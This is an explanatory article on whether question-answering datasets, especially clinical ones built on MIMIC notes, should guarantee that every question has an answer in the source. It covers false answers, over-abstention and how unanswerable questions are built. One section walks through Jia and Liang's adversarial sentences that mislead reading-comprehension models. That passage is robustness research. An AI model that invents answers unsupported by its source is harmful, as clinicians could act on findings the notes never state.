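# Answerability in question-answering datasets: whether every question should have an answer in the source

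## What does it mean for a source to answer a question?

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that deals with systems that answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers build question-answering datasets to train and compare these systems. Each question in a dataset comes with a source, such as an encyclopedia paragraph or a patient's hospital notes, from which the system must draw its answer.

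People who build a question-answering dataset can keep only the questions that the source answers, which gives the dataset an answer guarantee, or they can include questions that the source does not answer and expect the system to recognize them. In medicine this choice affects patients, because a system that handles missing answers badly may invent a finding or leave out one that is in the notes. With either approach, the builders must judge whether a source answers a question, which is hard when the source is half a page of medical shorthand.

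### What a dataset contains

A typical entry has a source, a question, a reference answer that a person wrote or marked, and often a label recording whether the source answers the question. For example, one entry in *RadQA* (Soni and Roberts, 2022), a dataset of questions about radiology reports, contains the text of a chest X-ray report and the question "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" (the cardiac silhouette is the outline of the heart on the film). The reference answer is "enlarged in size". The entry also includes the number 221, which is the character position where that phrase begins, and a field called "is_impossible" with the value "false".

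RadQA copies its format from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of the passage, called a span, and finding that span is called extractive question answering. *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of the field by Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), explains that the format caught on because people have to write only the questions, and because the limited range of possible answers makes it easier to define a correct one. However, extractive datasets suit questions whose answers the text contains directly, and do badly with questions that require interpretation or inference to things left unstated.

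In free-text answering, the system writes a reply in its own words. This allows any question, but most questions have many acceptable answers, which makes grading difficult. Abstentions are also harder to identify. An extractive system abstains by returning no span, which can't be mistaken for an answer. A free-text system can reply that the report does not mention a fracture but that one is unlikely, and someone then has to decide whether to count that as an abstention or an answer.

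### The clinical sources

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's stored information about a patient. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2024) divides EHR contents into structured data, such as database tables that use standard terms, and unstructured data, such as notes in prose. A system usually translates the question into a database query to search the tables, and looks for a span of text in the notes. The review distinguishes this from medical question answering over journal articles. A system that reads articles can draw on many of them and give the consensus answer, but only a patient's own record can show whether a doctor stopped that patient's metformin.

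Two kinds of document recur in this literature. A discharge summary, which a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital, records why the patient came, what happened during the stay and what treatment should follow. A radiology report is a radiologist's reading of an X-ray or scan. *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) describes its usual parts. It opens with the referral, where the physician who ordered the examination gives the patient's condition and the reason for the request. The Findings section describes the images in detail, and the Impression section summarises the findings, largely with the referral in mind.

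Privacy law keeps most such documents from researchers, so much of the field relies on one public collection, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its third version, MIMIC-III, appeared in 2015 with data on over 40,000 patients, and many of the datasets, including RadQA, are built on it. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) presents its successor, which covers people admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Researchers get access after training in human-subjects research and signing a data use agreement. The current release, 3.1, has data on roughly 365,000 people and 546,000 hospitalizations, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying clinical data through language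 models.

The public copy of MIMIC contains less than the hospital's own files. The documentation for the fourth version lists only discharge summaries and radiology reports among the free-text notes, and software has replaced names, places and other identifying details in them with three underscores. If a doctor asks which hospital transferred a patient, the original chart may well give the name, while the public copy gives "___". The same question about the same patient can therefore be answerable from one source but not the other.

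### A relation between a question and a source

Answerability is a property of a question and a source together. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) defines it for a pair (*c*, *q*), where *c* is a context and *q* a question. The label *y* is 0 if the context contains enough information to answer the question and 1 if it does not. Because the label applies to the pair, "unanswerable question" is shorthand for "unanswerable from this source".

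The RadQA question about the heart appears in the file twice, each time with a different source. With the Findings as the source, the answer is "enlarged in size". With the Impression as the source, which reports fluid in and around the lungs due to heart failure, the question is marked unanswerable ("is_impossible" is "true"). Heart failure often goes with an enlarged heart, but the annotators did not treat a report of heart failure as enough to establish that the heart was enlarged.

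For SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, asked crowdworkers for questions that were impossible to answer "based on the paragraph alone". They compare judging whether a paragraph answers a question to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. This comparison gives a test for yes/no questions, which can be rephrased as statements. If the source entails the statement, the answer is yes. If the source contradicts it, the answer is no, and if the source is neutral, it doesn't answer the question.

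The following invented report is enough to try this out.

> *Reason for examination:* 61-year-old woman with fever and a new central line. Check line position; pneumothorax? pneumonia?
>
> *Findings:* The tip of the right jugular catheter lies in the superior vena cava. No pneumothorax. New patchy opacity at the left lung base. The heart is normal in size.
>
> *Impression:* New opacity at the left lung base. Catheter tip in the superior vena cava.

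**Where is the tip of the catheter?** The report states that it is in the superior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the upper body to the heart, so a system only has to copy the phrase.

**Is there a pneumothorax?** A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and inserting a central line can cause one. The span "No pneumothorax" gives the answer, which is no. This negative finding counts as an answer, and it is one of the things the physician ordered the film to find out. Soni and colleagues also count such spans as answers. In a sample of 100 answerable RadQA questions, 23 had an answer in negated form.

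**Are there signs of pneumonia?** The word "pneumonia" appears only in the referral, as a question. But a physician knows that a new patchy opacity, an area that looks whiter than it should, can be a sign of pneumonia, particularly in a patient with a fever. The report therefore supports an answer that it does not state. It would not be enough to answer "Does she have pneumonia?", because collapsed lung tissue can look similar.

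**Are there any rib fractures?** The report does not mention the ribs, so the question is unanswerable. "No" is a reasonable guess about the patient, since a radiologist who saw a broken rib would probably have written it down, but the strength of that guess depends on how closely the radiologist looked at the ribs, which the report does not record. Similarly, annotators in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) marked the question "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?" unanswerable from a passage about Nintendo 64 games that never mentions Australia. The omission might hint at "no", but it does not establish it. An omission can count as a negative answer when the source is meant to be complete. For example, if a list of all the drugs a patient takes does not include warfarin, it supports the answer that the patient is not taking warfarin.

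Of the four, the pneumonia question is the hardest to fit to the definition, because whether the source answers it depends on what the reader already knows. *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* (Davis, 2020) gives a non-medical parallel. Many American readers can tell from a sentence about Union and Confederate forces at the Battle of Olustee which war the battle belonged to. Fewer could do so from a comparable sentence about the Battle of White Mountain, though a Czech audience might do much better.

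RadQA deals with this by using physicians as the readers, which is necessary because 73 of the 100 sampled questions needed medical or general knowledge to connect question and answer. Even physicians disagree on borderline cases. For the question "Do we see any fluid in the pulmonary interstitial spaces?", which concerns fluid within the lung tissue, one annotator marked a phrase about fluid around the lung and the other marked no answer. They settled on no answer. When the question was whether another X-ray showed consolidated lungs, one marked "patchy opacities" and the other marked no answer, but this time they settled on the opacities as the answer. So the definition also depends on the knowledge that the reader may bring to the source, which the formal pair (*c*, *q*) leaves out.

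### What an unanswerable question is not

A system may have good reason to withhold an answer even when the source contains one. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, separates the reasons for abstaining by giving each its own function with values from 0 to 1. For an input *x* and a candidate response *y*, *a*(*x*) measures how far the input can be answered, *c*(*x*, *y*) measures the model's confidence in the response, and *h* measures how well the input and the response accord with human values. The system abstains completely if any of these is 0 and answers outright if all are 1. Otherwise, it combines them by a rule the designer chooses. Only *a*(*x*) concerns answerability, and the source is part of *x*.

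A question that the source does not answer is easily confused with one that the model cannot answer. One SQuAD 2.0 paragraph reports that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" Many models can name Alexandre Yersin, but the question is unanswerable from that source because the paragraph does not mention him. Conversely, a model may fail to find an answer that is in the text. In a hospital, relying on general knowledge can cause serious harm. A model may have learned the usual dose of a drug in training, but if the discharge summary omits the dose that this patient received, the usual dose is only a very plausible guess.

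**A false premise** is something untrue that a question takes for granted. "Which side is the pneumothorax on?" has one if the source is the report above. No span gives a side, so an extractive dataset would normally label the question unanswerable. But the questioner needs to know that there is no pneumothorax, which is in the report, and Davis argues that the better reply to such questions is to deny the premise. Questions with false premises and unanswerable questions are overlapping categories, but they are not the same. For example, "Which rib is broken?" is unanswerable from the report, but we can't tell from the report whether its premise is false. Davis also classes all the types of genuinely unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 as cases of an invalid premise. This seems too broad, because somebody did discover *Y. pestis*, so asking who did involves no false premise. *Challenges in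 Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) puts false premises under invalid questions and answers, along with queries too ill-defined to interpret.

Those ill-defined queries are close to **underspecified questions**, a term with two senses that *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates. In the first sense, the context lacks a necessary detail. In the paper's example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. That question is unanswerable in the ordinary sense, and a fuller source would make it answerable. In the second sense, the question itself is unclear. If a patient has two catheters and a nurse asks "Where is the line?", the report may give a location for each, so the sensible response is to ask which line the nurse means.

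Last, a model may decline for reasons of **safety**, privacy or policy. For example, it may refuse to repeat a lethal dose that a toxicology note states plainly. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude such refusals from their scope, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also treats them as distinct from refusals for lack of knowledge. The distinction matters for datasets because the two kinds of refusal can look identical. A model that withholds a patient's HIV result on privacy grounds has declined an answerable question, but a scorer that records only whether the model answered does not capture the reason.

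### Two decisions and two errors

A system that may abstain has to decide, in separate steps or in a single pass, whether the source answers a question and what the answer is. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, base their evaluation on this distinction. A system can get the first decision right and the second wrong. For instance, if it replies to the catheter question with "the left lung base", it is right to attempt an answer but gives the wrong one.

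The first decision can go wrong in two ways. A false answer is an answer to an unanswerable question, such as "No rib fractures" in response to the invented report. To a clinician it looks just like "No pneumothorax", although the radiologist wrote only the latter. The reply is a false answer even if the woman's ribs are intact, because it presents as the report's content something the report does not support. The opposite error, over-abstention, is declining to answer an answerable question, for example by replying that the report gives no information about pneumonia. The clinician then has to go back to the full text, as Sinha and McDonald note, or may trust the reply and overlook the opacity.

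A system's false-answer rate (FAR) is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, and its over-abstention rate (OAR) is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A system can bring its FAR to zero by always abstaining, or its OAR to zero by always answering. A dataset that guarantees an answer to every question can be used to measure only OAR, because it contains no unanswerable questions.

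## Why have datasets guaranteed an answer, and what does the guarantee cost?

The answer guarantee is older than SQuAD, and one of the field's main evaluations dropped it long before SQuAD appeared. This was the question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which is organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Systems in the track had to find short answers in a large collection of documents. In her overview in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), Ellen Voorhees explains that questions in the track's third year were "no longer guaranteed to have an answer in the collection", which made the task harder and more realistic. Her wording implies that answers were guaranteed in the first two years. A system could now return "NIL" if it found no answer. A team from Montreal decided when to do so by looking for a sharp drop in score between its candidate answers.

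According to NIST's *Question Source*, a slide about the test set, 49 of the 500 questions had no known answer, meaning that NIST's assessor had not found one and no system had returned a correct one with a supporting document. NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* lists another 30 such questions. SQuAD's guarantee of an answer in 2016 was therefore a return, for good reasons, to an arrangement that TREC had left fifteen years earlier.

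### The case for a guarantee

The phrase "no known answer" is cautious because it is hard to show that an answer is missing. An annotator can show that a question is answerable by pointing to the span, but confirming that it is unanswerable requires reading the whole source, and the label is wrong if the annotator overlooked even one sentence that answers it. This checking is a nuisance for a single paragraph and a large part of the work for a long discharge summary.

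The pay for SQuAD gives an idea of how much money guaranteeing an answer saves. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $9 an hour and allowed about four minutes to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the answers. That is 12 cents per question and answer if the worker managed all five. For the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, they allowed seven minutes per paragraph at $10.50 an hour, or about 25 cents a question. In medicine the annotators are clinicians, and Bardhan and colleagues say that so few labelled datasets exist partly because annotation needs clinicians' time and expertise. A team that can afford a thousand questions from physicians may well prefer to get a reference answer for every question than to have three hundred without one.

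Guaranteeing an answer also makes scoring simpler. The usual score for a span is token F1, which measures how many words the prediction shares with the reference. Precision *P* is the share of predicted words that are in the reference, recall *R* is the share of reference words that are in the prediction, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference is "left lung base" and the system returns "lung base", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100. When every question has an answer, the average F1 over the test set measures only how well a system finds spans.

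Unanswerable questions make that average harder to interpret. Suppose half the questions in a test are unanswerable, and a system earns 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for answering it. A system that never abstains and averages 0.9 on the answerable half scores 0.45 overall. A system that averages only 0.5 on the answerable half but abstains on 40% of the unanswerable questions also scores 0.45. Someone trying to build a better span-finder would learn little from that score. Reporting the two halves separately solves most of this problem, so the scoring argument is weaker than the argument from cost.

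The guarantee is also realistic for some uses. A hospital extracting the admission date from each discharge summary can usually count on the date being there, so a system that sometimes declines to answer is less useful.

Even so, SQuAD's guarantee was not perfect. Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least two more workers answer each question in the development and test sets, and told them to submit the question without an answer if no span answered it. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers gave no answer.

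### Unanswerable questions that researchers collected and set aside

Two other large datasets of the period began without guaranteeing an answer and added the guarantee later. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted questions that reflected curiosity about an article, so they showed one group of crowdworkers only the headline and summary points of a CNN story and asked what they would like to know. A second group then looked for the answers in the full article, or marked that the article had none. Trischler and colleagues expected some questions to be unanswerable and welcomed them, because they thought that recognising inadequate information was an important and overlooked ability.

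Workers agreed on an answer for 86.0% of the 119,633 questions, agreed that there was none for 9.5%, and reached no agreement on the remaining 4.5%. The experiments used only the questions with an agreed answer, and a footnote describes identifying the unanswerable questions as future work.

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took questions and answers from trivia websites and searched Wikipedia and the web for documents that might support them. They removed documents that did not contain the answer, which left 95,956 of the 110,495 question-answer pairs. In a footnote, they note that the data could support a task in which a model must learn when to abstain, but they leave this to future work.

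Neither team explains the decision at length, but it is understandable given the models of the time. The two neural models in the NewsQA experiments, for instance, answered by choosing a start and an end word in the article and could not output "no answer".

TriviaQA's filter was also loose, since it checked only that the answer string occurred somewhere in the document. One question asks which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A document that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film contains the right string but does not connect the film to the campaign. A human annotator found that the evidence answered 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% of those with web documents. The dataset therefore treated between a fifth and a quarter of the questions as answerable when the source did not support the answer. A model that gave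 the expected answer to one of these questions was marked correct, even though it could not have learned the answer from the document.

### Picking the best match

When a dataset guarantees that every question has an answer in the source, a model only has to find the likeliest span, not determine whether the source answers the question. Asked "Where is the fracture?" about a report that mentions no fracture, such a model can still return a phrase of the right type, like "the left lung base".

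The mathematics of training makes this more precise. A typical extractive model gives each candidate span *s* a score *f*(*s*) and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*s*) = exp *f*(*s*) / Σ exp *f*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates in the passage. Training raises the probability of the reference span. If we add 10 to every score in a passage, the probabilities stay exactly the same, so training rewards a model for putting the right span above the others and is indifferent to how high the scores are. Nothing teaches the model that a score can be too low for even the top candidate to be an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues, introducing SQuAD 2.0, call the guarantee "one root cause" of models' habit of selecting the most related span without checking that the text supports it.

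The best-known evidence of that habit comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added one misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and left the question and the correct answer alone. One paragraph reports that Nikola Tesla's uncles paid for him to go to Prague in January 1880, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The main procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

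1. A program alters the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. Tesla becomes Tadakatsu, and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here Chicago.
3. It combines the two into a statement.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

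The result is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." This sentence shares many words with the question but is irrelevant to it, so the answer is still Prague. AddSent tries up to five such sentences on the model and keeps the one that makes the model's answer worst.

Average F1 across sixteen published models, on a sample of 1,000 questions, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang added the most damaging of several sentences. Some of that fall comes from picking the worst sentence. When they added a single approved sentence at random, the models averaged about 47. In a further test on four models, they added ten-word strings, which could contain any words and were chosen by repeatedly querying the model. Average F1 fell to 6.7, even though the strings were gibberish.

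People did much better, with crowdworkers scoring 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a random added sentence. Their score fell to 79.5 with AddSent, but Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to ordinary mistakes, because the procedure counts the worst result from up to five attempts.

These results show that the models were poor at telling a sentence that answers the question from one that only resembles it. The results are only indirect evidence about the guarantee, because every question in the test still had an answer in the paragraph. A model that chose Chicago made an extraction error and did not give a false answer in the sense used here. Models can also be trained to resist distracting sentences while every question keeps its guaranteed answer. *Know What You Don't Know* reports that models trained on similar examples are not easily fooled by Jia and Liang's method.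 But *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) warns that a model can simply learn to ignore distractors that follow a fixed pattern, and therefore varies both their position and the fake answers. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that a later BERT-based model scored best on Jia and Liang's examples largely because it was better at SQuAD in general, with little added robustness.

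Better training of this kind improves how a model ranks candidate answers. The model could rank Prague above Chicago every time and still return Chicago if the sentence about Prague were deleted. To learn to return no answer, it needs examples where that is the correct output, and a dataset that guarantees an answer has none.

### Clinical datasets that keep the guarantee

The most widely used dataset of questions about patient records is emrQA, which Pampari and colleagues released in 2018. Bardhan and colleagues put its popularity down to its size (455,837 question-answer pairs) and its similarity to SQuAD's format. Nobody could pay clinicians to write that many questions, so its makers filled in templates, in roughly these steps:

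1. Clinical experts supply question templates with a gap, such as "What is the dosage of |medication|?", and link each to a formal representation, here *MedicationEvent(|medication|) [dosage=x]*.
2. A program takes existing annotations of clinical notes, which other researchers had made for other tasks. One might record that a note mentions nitroglycerin at a dose of 40 mg.
3. It puts "nitroglycerin" into the gap and takes "40 mg" as the answer.

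The guarantee is a by-product of this method. The program generates a question about the dose of nitroglycerin because somebody has already marked that dose in the note. It doesn't generate one about a dose that the doctor forgot to write down, which is when a clinician would most want a system to abstain.

emrQA's questions are also extremely repetitive. *Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (Lehman, Lialin and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 analysis by Yue and colleagues, which found that a 5% sample of the questions was enough to train a model. In one part of the dataset, 96% of questions contained key phrases that overlapped with the answer.

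Yue and colleagues tried to improve on this in 2021 with CliniQG4QA, which some later papers call MIMIC-QA. It has 1,287 questions about 36 discharge summaries. A question-generating model wrote 975, and people checked the results. Medical experts wrote the other 312 from scratch and could only ask questions that the summary answered. Lehman and colleagues, who were introducing their own dataset, examined samples of both kinds and judged that 96% of the machine-made questions and 54% of the human-written ones were emrQA templates with the gaps filled in. They also found that 85% of the machine-made questions and 75% of the human-written ones repeated the exact key phrases of the answer. They infer from this that even the human writers probably chose the answer span before writing the question.

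In *Give me Some Hard Questions*, Bai, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) report that 98.8% of the dataset's questions share words with the note. This figure is less informative than the 75% and 85%, because the notes average almost 1,900 words and most sensible questions would share a word with a text that long. GPT-4o, without any training on the dataset, reached an F1 of only 58.5. Bai and colleagues explain that a symptom often appears twice in a discharge summary, in the header and again in the main text. The annotators tended to mark the first mention, while the model tended to return the second. So guaranteeing an answer doesn't make scoring reliable unless the answer also occurs in only one place.

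*EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 rather than templates to write its questions. GPT-4 read the discharge summaries of 1,000 patients and wrote one question per patient, with a complete answer and four wrong options. Three clinicians removed 38 questions, reworded 206 and corrected 338 answers. The remaining 962 questions cover ten topics, and some require the reader to compare several hospital stays. But every question has an answer, because GPT-4 wrote the two together. The multiple-choice version also always includes the right answer among its five options.

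Kweon and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a guaranteed dataset can be useful. Three clinicians marked the replies of 19 language models to 300 questions from DiSCQ, whose questions physicians wrote without having to make sure that the notes answered them. The ranking of the models on EHRNoteQA's open-ended questions correlated with the clinicians' rankings at 0.77 to 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. For emrQA the correlation was 0.65 to 0.70, and for CliniQG4QA 0.50 to 0.54. All three datasets guarantee an answer, so the guarantee can't explain the differences between them. However, the clinicians marked each reply only as correct or incorrect, which doesn't separate invented answers from other errors. A hospital could use EHRNoteQA to choose the better of two models and still not know how often either one gives a dose that isn't in the notes.

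**ArchEHR-QA** uses real questions from a public health forum. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course of Hospitalization*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) paired forum posts with MIMIC discharge summaries of other patients. A search program returned ten summaries for each post, and they kept only those that could serve as evidence for an answer. They then edited the post slightly so that its details fitted the summary. Clinicians wrote an answer of about 75 words for each of the 134 cases, and Soni and Demner-Fushman report no case in which the summary lacks an answer.

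The guarantee here comes from matching, and its effects are easiest to see where the match is loose. In one case, the poster asks about a patient's chances of survival after bowel surgery and a blood infection. The clinician's version is about the expected course of recovery. The reference answer describes antibiotics, wound healing and a move to a rehabilitation centre, but includes no estimate of the patient's chances of survival.

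In another case, the poster's husband has tuberculous meningitis and takes his tablets at set times around breakfast and lunch. The poster asks whether this is the right way to take them. The clinician's version of the question is "Is there a specified order to take the prescribed medications?", and the reference answer describes a gradually decreasing dose of dexamethasone, a steroid. Llama 4, a language model from Meta, replied that the note mentioned no specific order. Soni and Demner-Fushman count this as an error, and it is one for the clinician's question, because the note sets out the steroid schedule. But the poster asked about timing the tablets around meals, which the reference answer doesn't cover. Llama 4's reply seems closer to the truth for that question, and the dataset has no way to credit it.

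### Which harm comes from the guarantee

The guarantee of an answer doesn't cause every fault in these datasets, although it can look that way because critics often list the faults together. Repetitiveness, for example, comes from the templates. A program could easily fill the gaps in emrQA's question templates with drugs that the patient never took, which would produce plenty of unanswerable questions but leave the dataset just as repetitive.

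Questions share wording with the source mostly because their writers could see the answer. Trischler and colleagues tested this with a simple program that picks the sentence with the most words in common with the question, giving rarer words more weight. Among questions with an answer, it found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% in SQuAD but only 35.4% in NewsQA. The main difference is that SQuAD's question writers were looking at the paragraph, while NewsQA's had seen only a headline and summary. News stories are also longer than encyclopedia paragraphs, but the program still did much better on SQuAD when Trischler and colleagues lengthened the SQuAD texts to compensate.

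Bai and colleagues' results on RadQA, whose question writers had not seen the findings, show the same pattern. They trained a model on questions that GPT-4o had written from radiology reports. On answerable questions, the model's answer overlapped the right span 72.9% of the time when the question shared a content word with the report, and 55.6% of the time when it shared none. Shared wording therefore makes a test easier whether or not the test guarantees an answer.

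The guarantee itself causes two problems. It rules out any training or testing on missing answers, and it changes which questions get asked, since a clinician who may only ask what the note answers has to leave out whatever the note's author forgot. In practice, these problems tend to occur with those caused by writing questions around known answers, because finding the answer first is the easiest way to be sure that a question has one.

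## How are unanswerable questions produced, and does the method matter?

Dataset builders can produce unanswerable questions by changing the source, changing the question, or collecting questions from people who have not read the source. The method matters because a model will learn any difference that helps it tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, even if that difference has nothing to do with what the source contains. If all the unanswerable questions about X-ray reports were about geography, a model could correctly abstain on every one of them without reading the reports.

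### Automatic methods

The method that takes the least work is to pair an answerable question with a different passage. "Where is the tip of the catheter?" becomes unanswerable if the source is the report of a patient without a catheter. In 2017, Clark and Gardner did this with SQuAD, pairing each question with other paragraphs from the same article. Their program chose the paragraphs by counting the words they shared with the question, giving rarer words more weight. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that these paragraphs were often not very relevant to the question, because an article has few paragraphs to choose from.

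Searching more widely finds closer matches, but some of those passages may answer the question. For the SQuAD-T dataset, which Davis describes, Tan and colleagues used a search engine to find the most relevant passage for each SQuAD question. They labelled the pair answerable if the passage included the answer and unanswerable if it did not. If a program checks this by searching for the answer's exact words, it will mislabel any passage that words the answer differently.

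The new passage may also contain nothing that could pass for an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which this was true of 65% of the automatically made unanswerable questions. If the question asks for a date and the passage has no dates, a model can abstain without understanding the question or the passage. Mahendru and colleagues used a cleverer version of pairing for questions about images. According to Davis, they took a question such as "Why is the ground wet?" and searched for an image that looked similar to the original but showed dry ground.

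A program can instead keep the passage and edit the question by rule. The first step of Jia and Liang's AddSent procedure does this, and the edited question about Tadakatsu has no answer in the paragraph about Tesla. For the invented X-ray report in the first section, changing "right" to "left" gives "Where is the tip of the left jugular catheter?" The passage is still relevant to the question and contains a plausible but wrong answer. But the program keeps making the same few kinds of change.

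### SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions that a model could not easily spot, so they set two requirements. The question had to look relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a model could abstain whenever the two shared few words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, a phrase of the type that the question asks for. If the question is "What company was founded in 1992?", the paragraph should mention a company.

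One paragraph in the dataset mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" meets both requirements because the paragraph does not name the treaty, and a careless reader could mistake the Bald Eagle Protection Act for the answer.

Crowdworkers wrote the questions as follows:

1. A worker received a whole SQuAD article and went through it paragraph by paragraph, with the existing answerable questions on display as inspiration.
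2. For each paragraph, the worker wrote up to five questions that it could not answer but that mentioned people, places or things in it.
3. For each question, the worker highlighted a phrase that looked like the answer.

The instructions showed how to adapt an existing question. The sample paragraph contains the answer to "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" Replacing "the United Nations Development Programme" with "the local government" makes the question unanswerable, although the paragraph mentions local government and still includes the UN definition, which could be mistaken for the answer.

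Rajpurkar and colleagues threw out the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because many of these people had struggled with the task and given up. This left 53,775 unanswerable questions, which they combined with the answerable ones from the original SQuAD. In the combined dataset, about a third of the training questions and half of the test questions are unanswerable. They also read 100 of the unanswerable questions and sorted them by type.

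| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | The text gives a projection from the Third Assessment Report; the question asks about the fourth. |
| Antonym | 20% | The text describes what let the rainforest spread; the question asks what led to its decline. |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
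| Negation | 9% | Pharmacies have outsourced some work; the question asks what they have never outsourced. |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city and came back; the question asks after which battle they left for good. |
| Other neutral | 24% | The text names the bacterium behind the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it. |
| Answerable after all | 7% | The worker made a mistake. |

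The planted phrases misled models. When the three models in the experiments gave a false answer, it matched the planted phrase exactly 49% to 55% of the time. People who gave false answers chose the planted phrase 46% of the time.

To test whether writing unanswerable questions by hand was worth the effort, Rajpurkar and colleagues made two more versions of SQuAD 2.0 that kept the answerable questions but replaced the unanswerable ones with roughly equal numbers of automatically generated ones. One version used Clark and Gardner's pairing method and the other used Jia and Liang's rules. They trained and tested each model on the same kind of data, giving full credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions. The best system scored 83.0 F1 with re-paired questions and 89.6 with rule-edited ones, but only 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.0 on SQuAD 2.0, so its questions were hard for the models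 but fair.

The rule-edited questions were the easiest of the three for the models, even though they stay on topic and usually leave a plausible answer in the paragraph. Meeting the two requirements is therefore not enough to make questions hard. Variety probably matters too, because a model can learn the patterns that a fixed set of rules produces. Jia and Liang's rules change names and numbers and replace words with their opposites, and the corresponding question types make up only 41% of the SQuAD 2.0 sample.

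### Beyond SQuAD 2.0

Later models did much better on SQuAD 2.0, but this didn't always mean that they could recognise a missing answer elsewhere. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don’t Know?*, trained a BERT model on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on very simple questions about single sentences. The questions asked when or where an event happened, and the unanswerable ones came in two kinds:

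- **Non-competitive** questions have no candidate of the right type in the sentence. An example is "When was the arrest?" for the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes."
- **Competitive** questions have a wrong candidate. One sentence is about a woman who went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election, and the question is "Where is the loss?"

The model scored 78.4 on SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions, meaning it gave false answers to about 22% of them. It scored 28.46 on the new non-competitive questions and 20.8 on the new competitive ones, which are false-answer rates of about 72% and 79%. The model therefore usually produced a span when asked for a date that the sentence didn't contain.

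A likely reason is that most unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions have altered wording, such as a swapped name or an added "never", and a model can learn to look for the alteration. "When was the arrest?" asks for something that the sentence leaves out, so it has no alteration to find. Every unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question was also supposed to have a plausible answer in the paragraph, so the model had little practice with sentences that offered none. Sulem and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that training the model first on textual entailment helped, raising scores to 75.61 on the non-competitive questions and 46.40 on the competitive ones. When they merged the entailment and neutral labels, the scores were only 47.15 and 26.00, so practice with the neutral label seems to have been important.

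The test is small, with about 250 questions of each kind, and some of the questions are stilted. Still, a clinical system will often get questions whose answers are simply missing from the source. If a doctor asks when the catheter went in and the X-ray report doesn't give the date, the question contains no trick for a model to detect.

### Questions from people who have not seen the source

Plain omissions turn up naturally when the people asking do not know what the source contains. Natural Questions, a dataset from Google, uses anonymised queries that people typed into its search engine. For a dataset in 11 languages, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, used a procedure that comes close to this:

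1. A native speaker read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that the prompt did not answer and that they wanted to know the answer to. The question could be almost unrelated to the prompt. From "Apple is a fruit", someone might go on to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of.
2. A program ran a Google search for the question on Wikipedia and took the top article.
3. Annotators looked for a paragraph in the article that answered the question, or recorded that there was none.

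Between 46% and 82% of questions, depending on the language, had no answer in their article, even though nobody tried to write unanswerable questions. Clark and colleagues add that questions from people who don't know the answer are more often underspecified. For example, "What is sugar made from?" could be about chemistry or plants.

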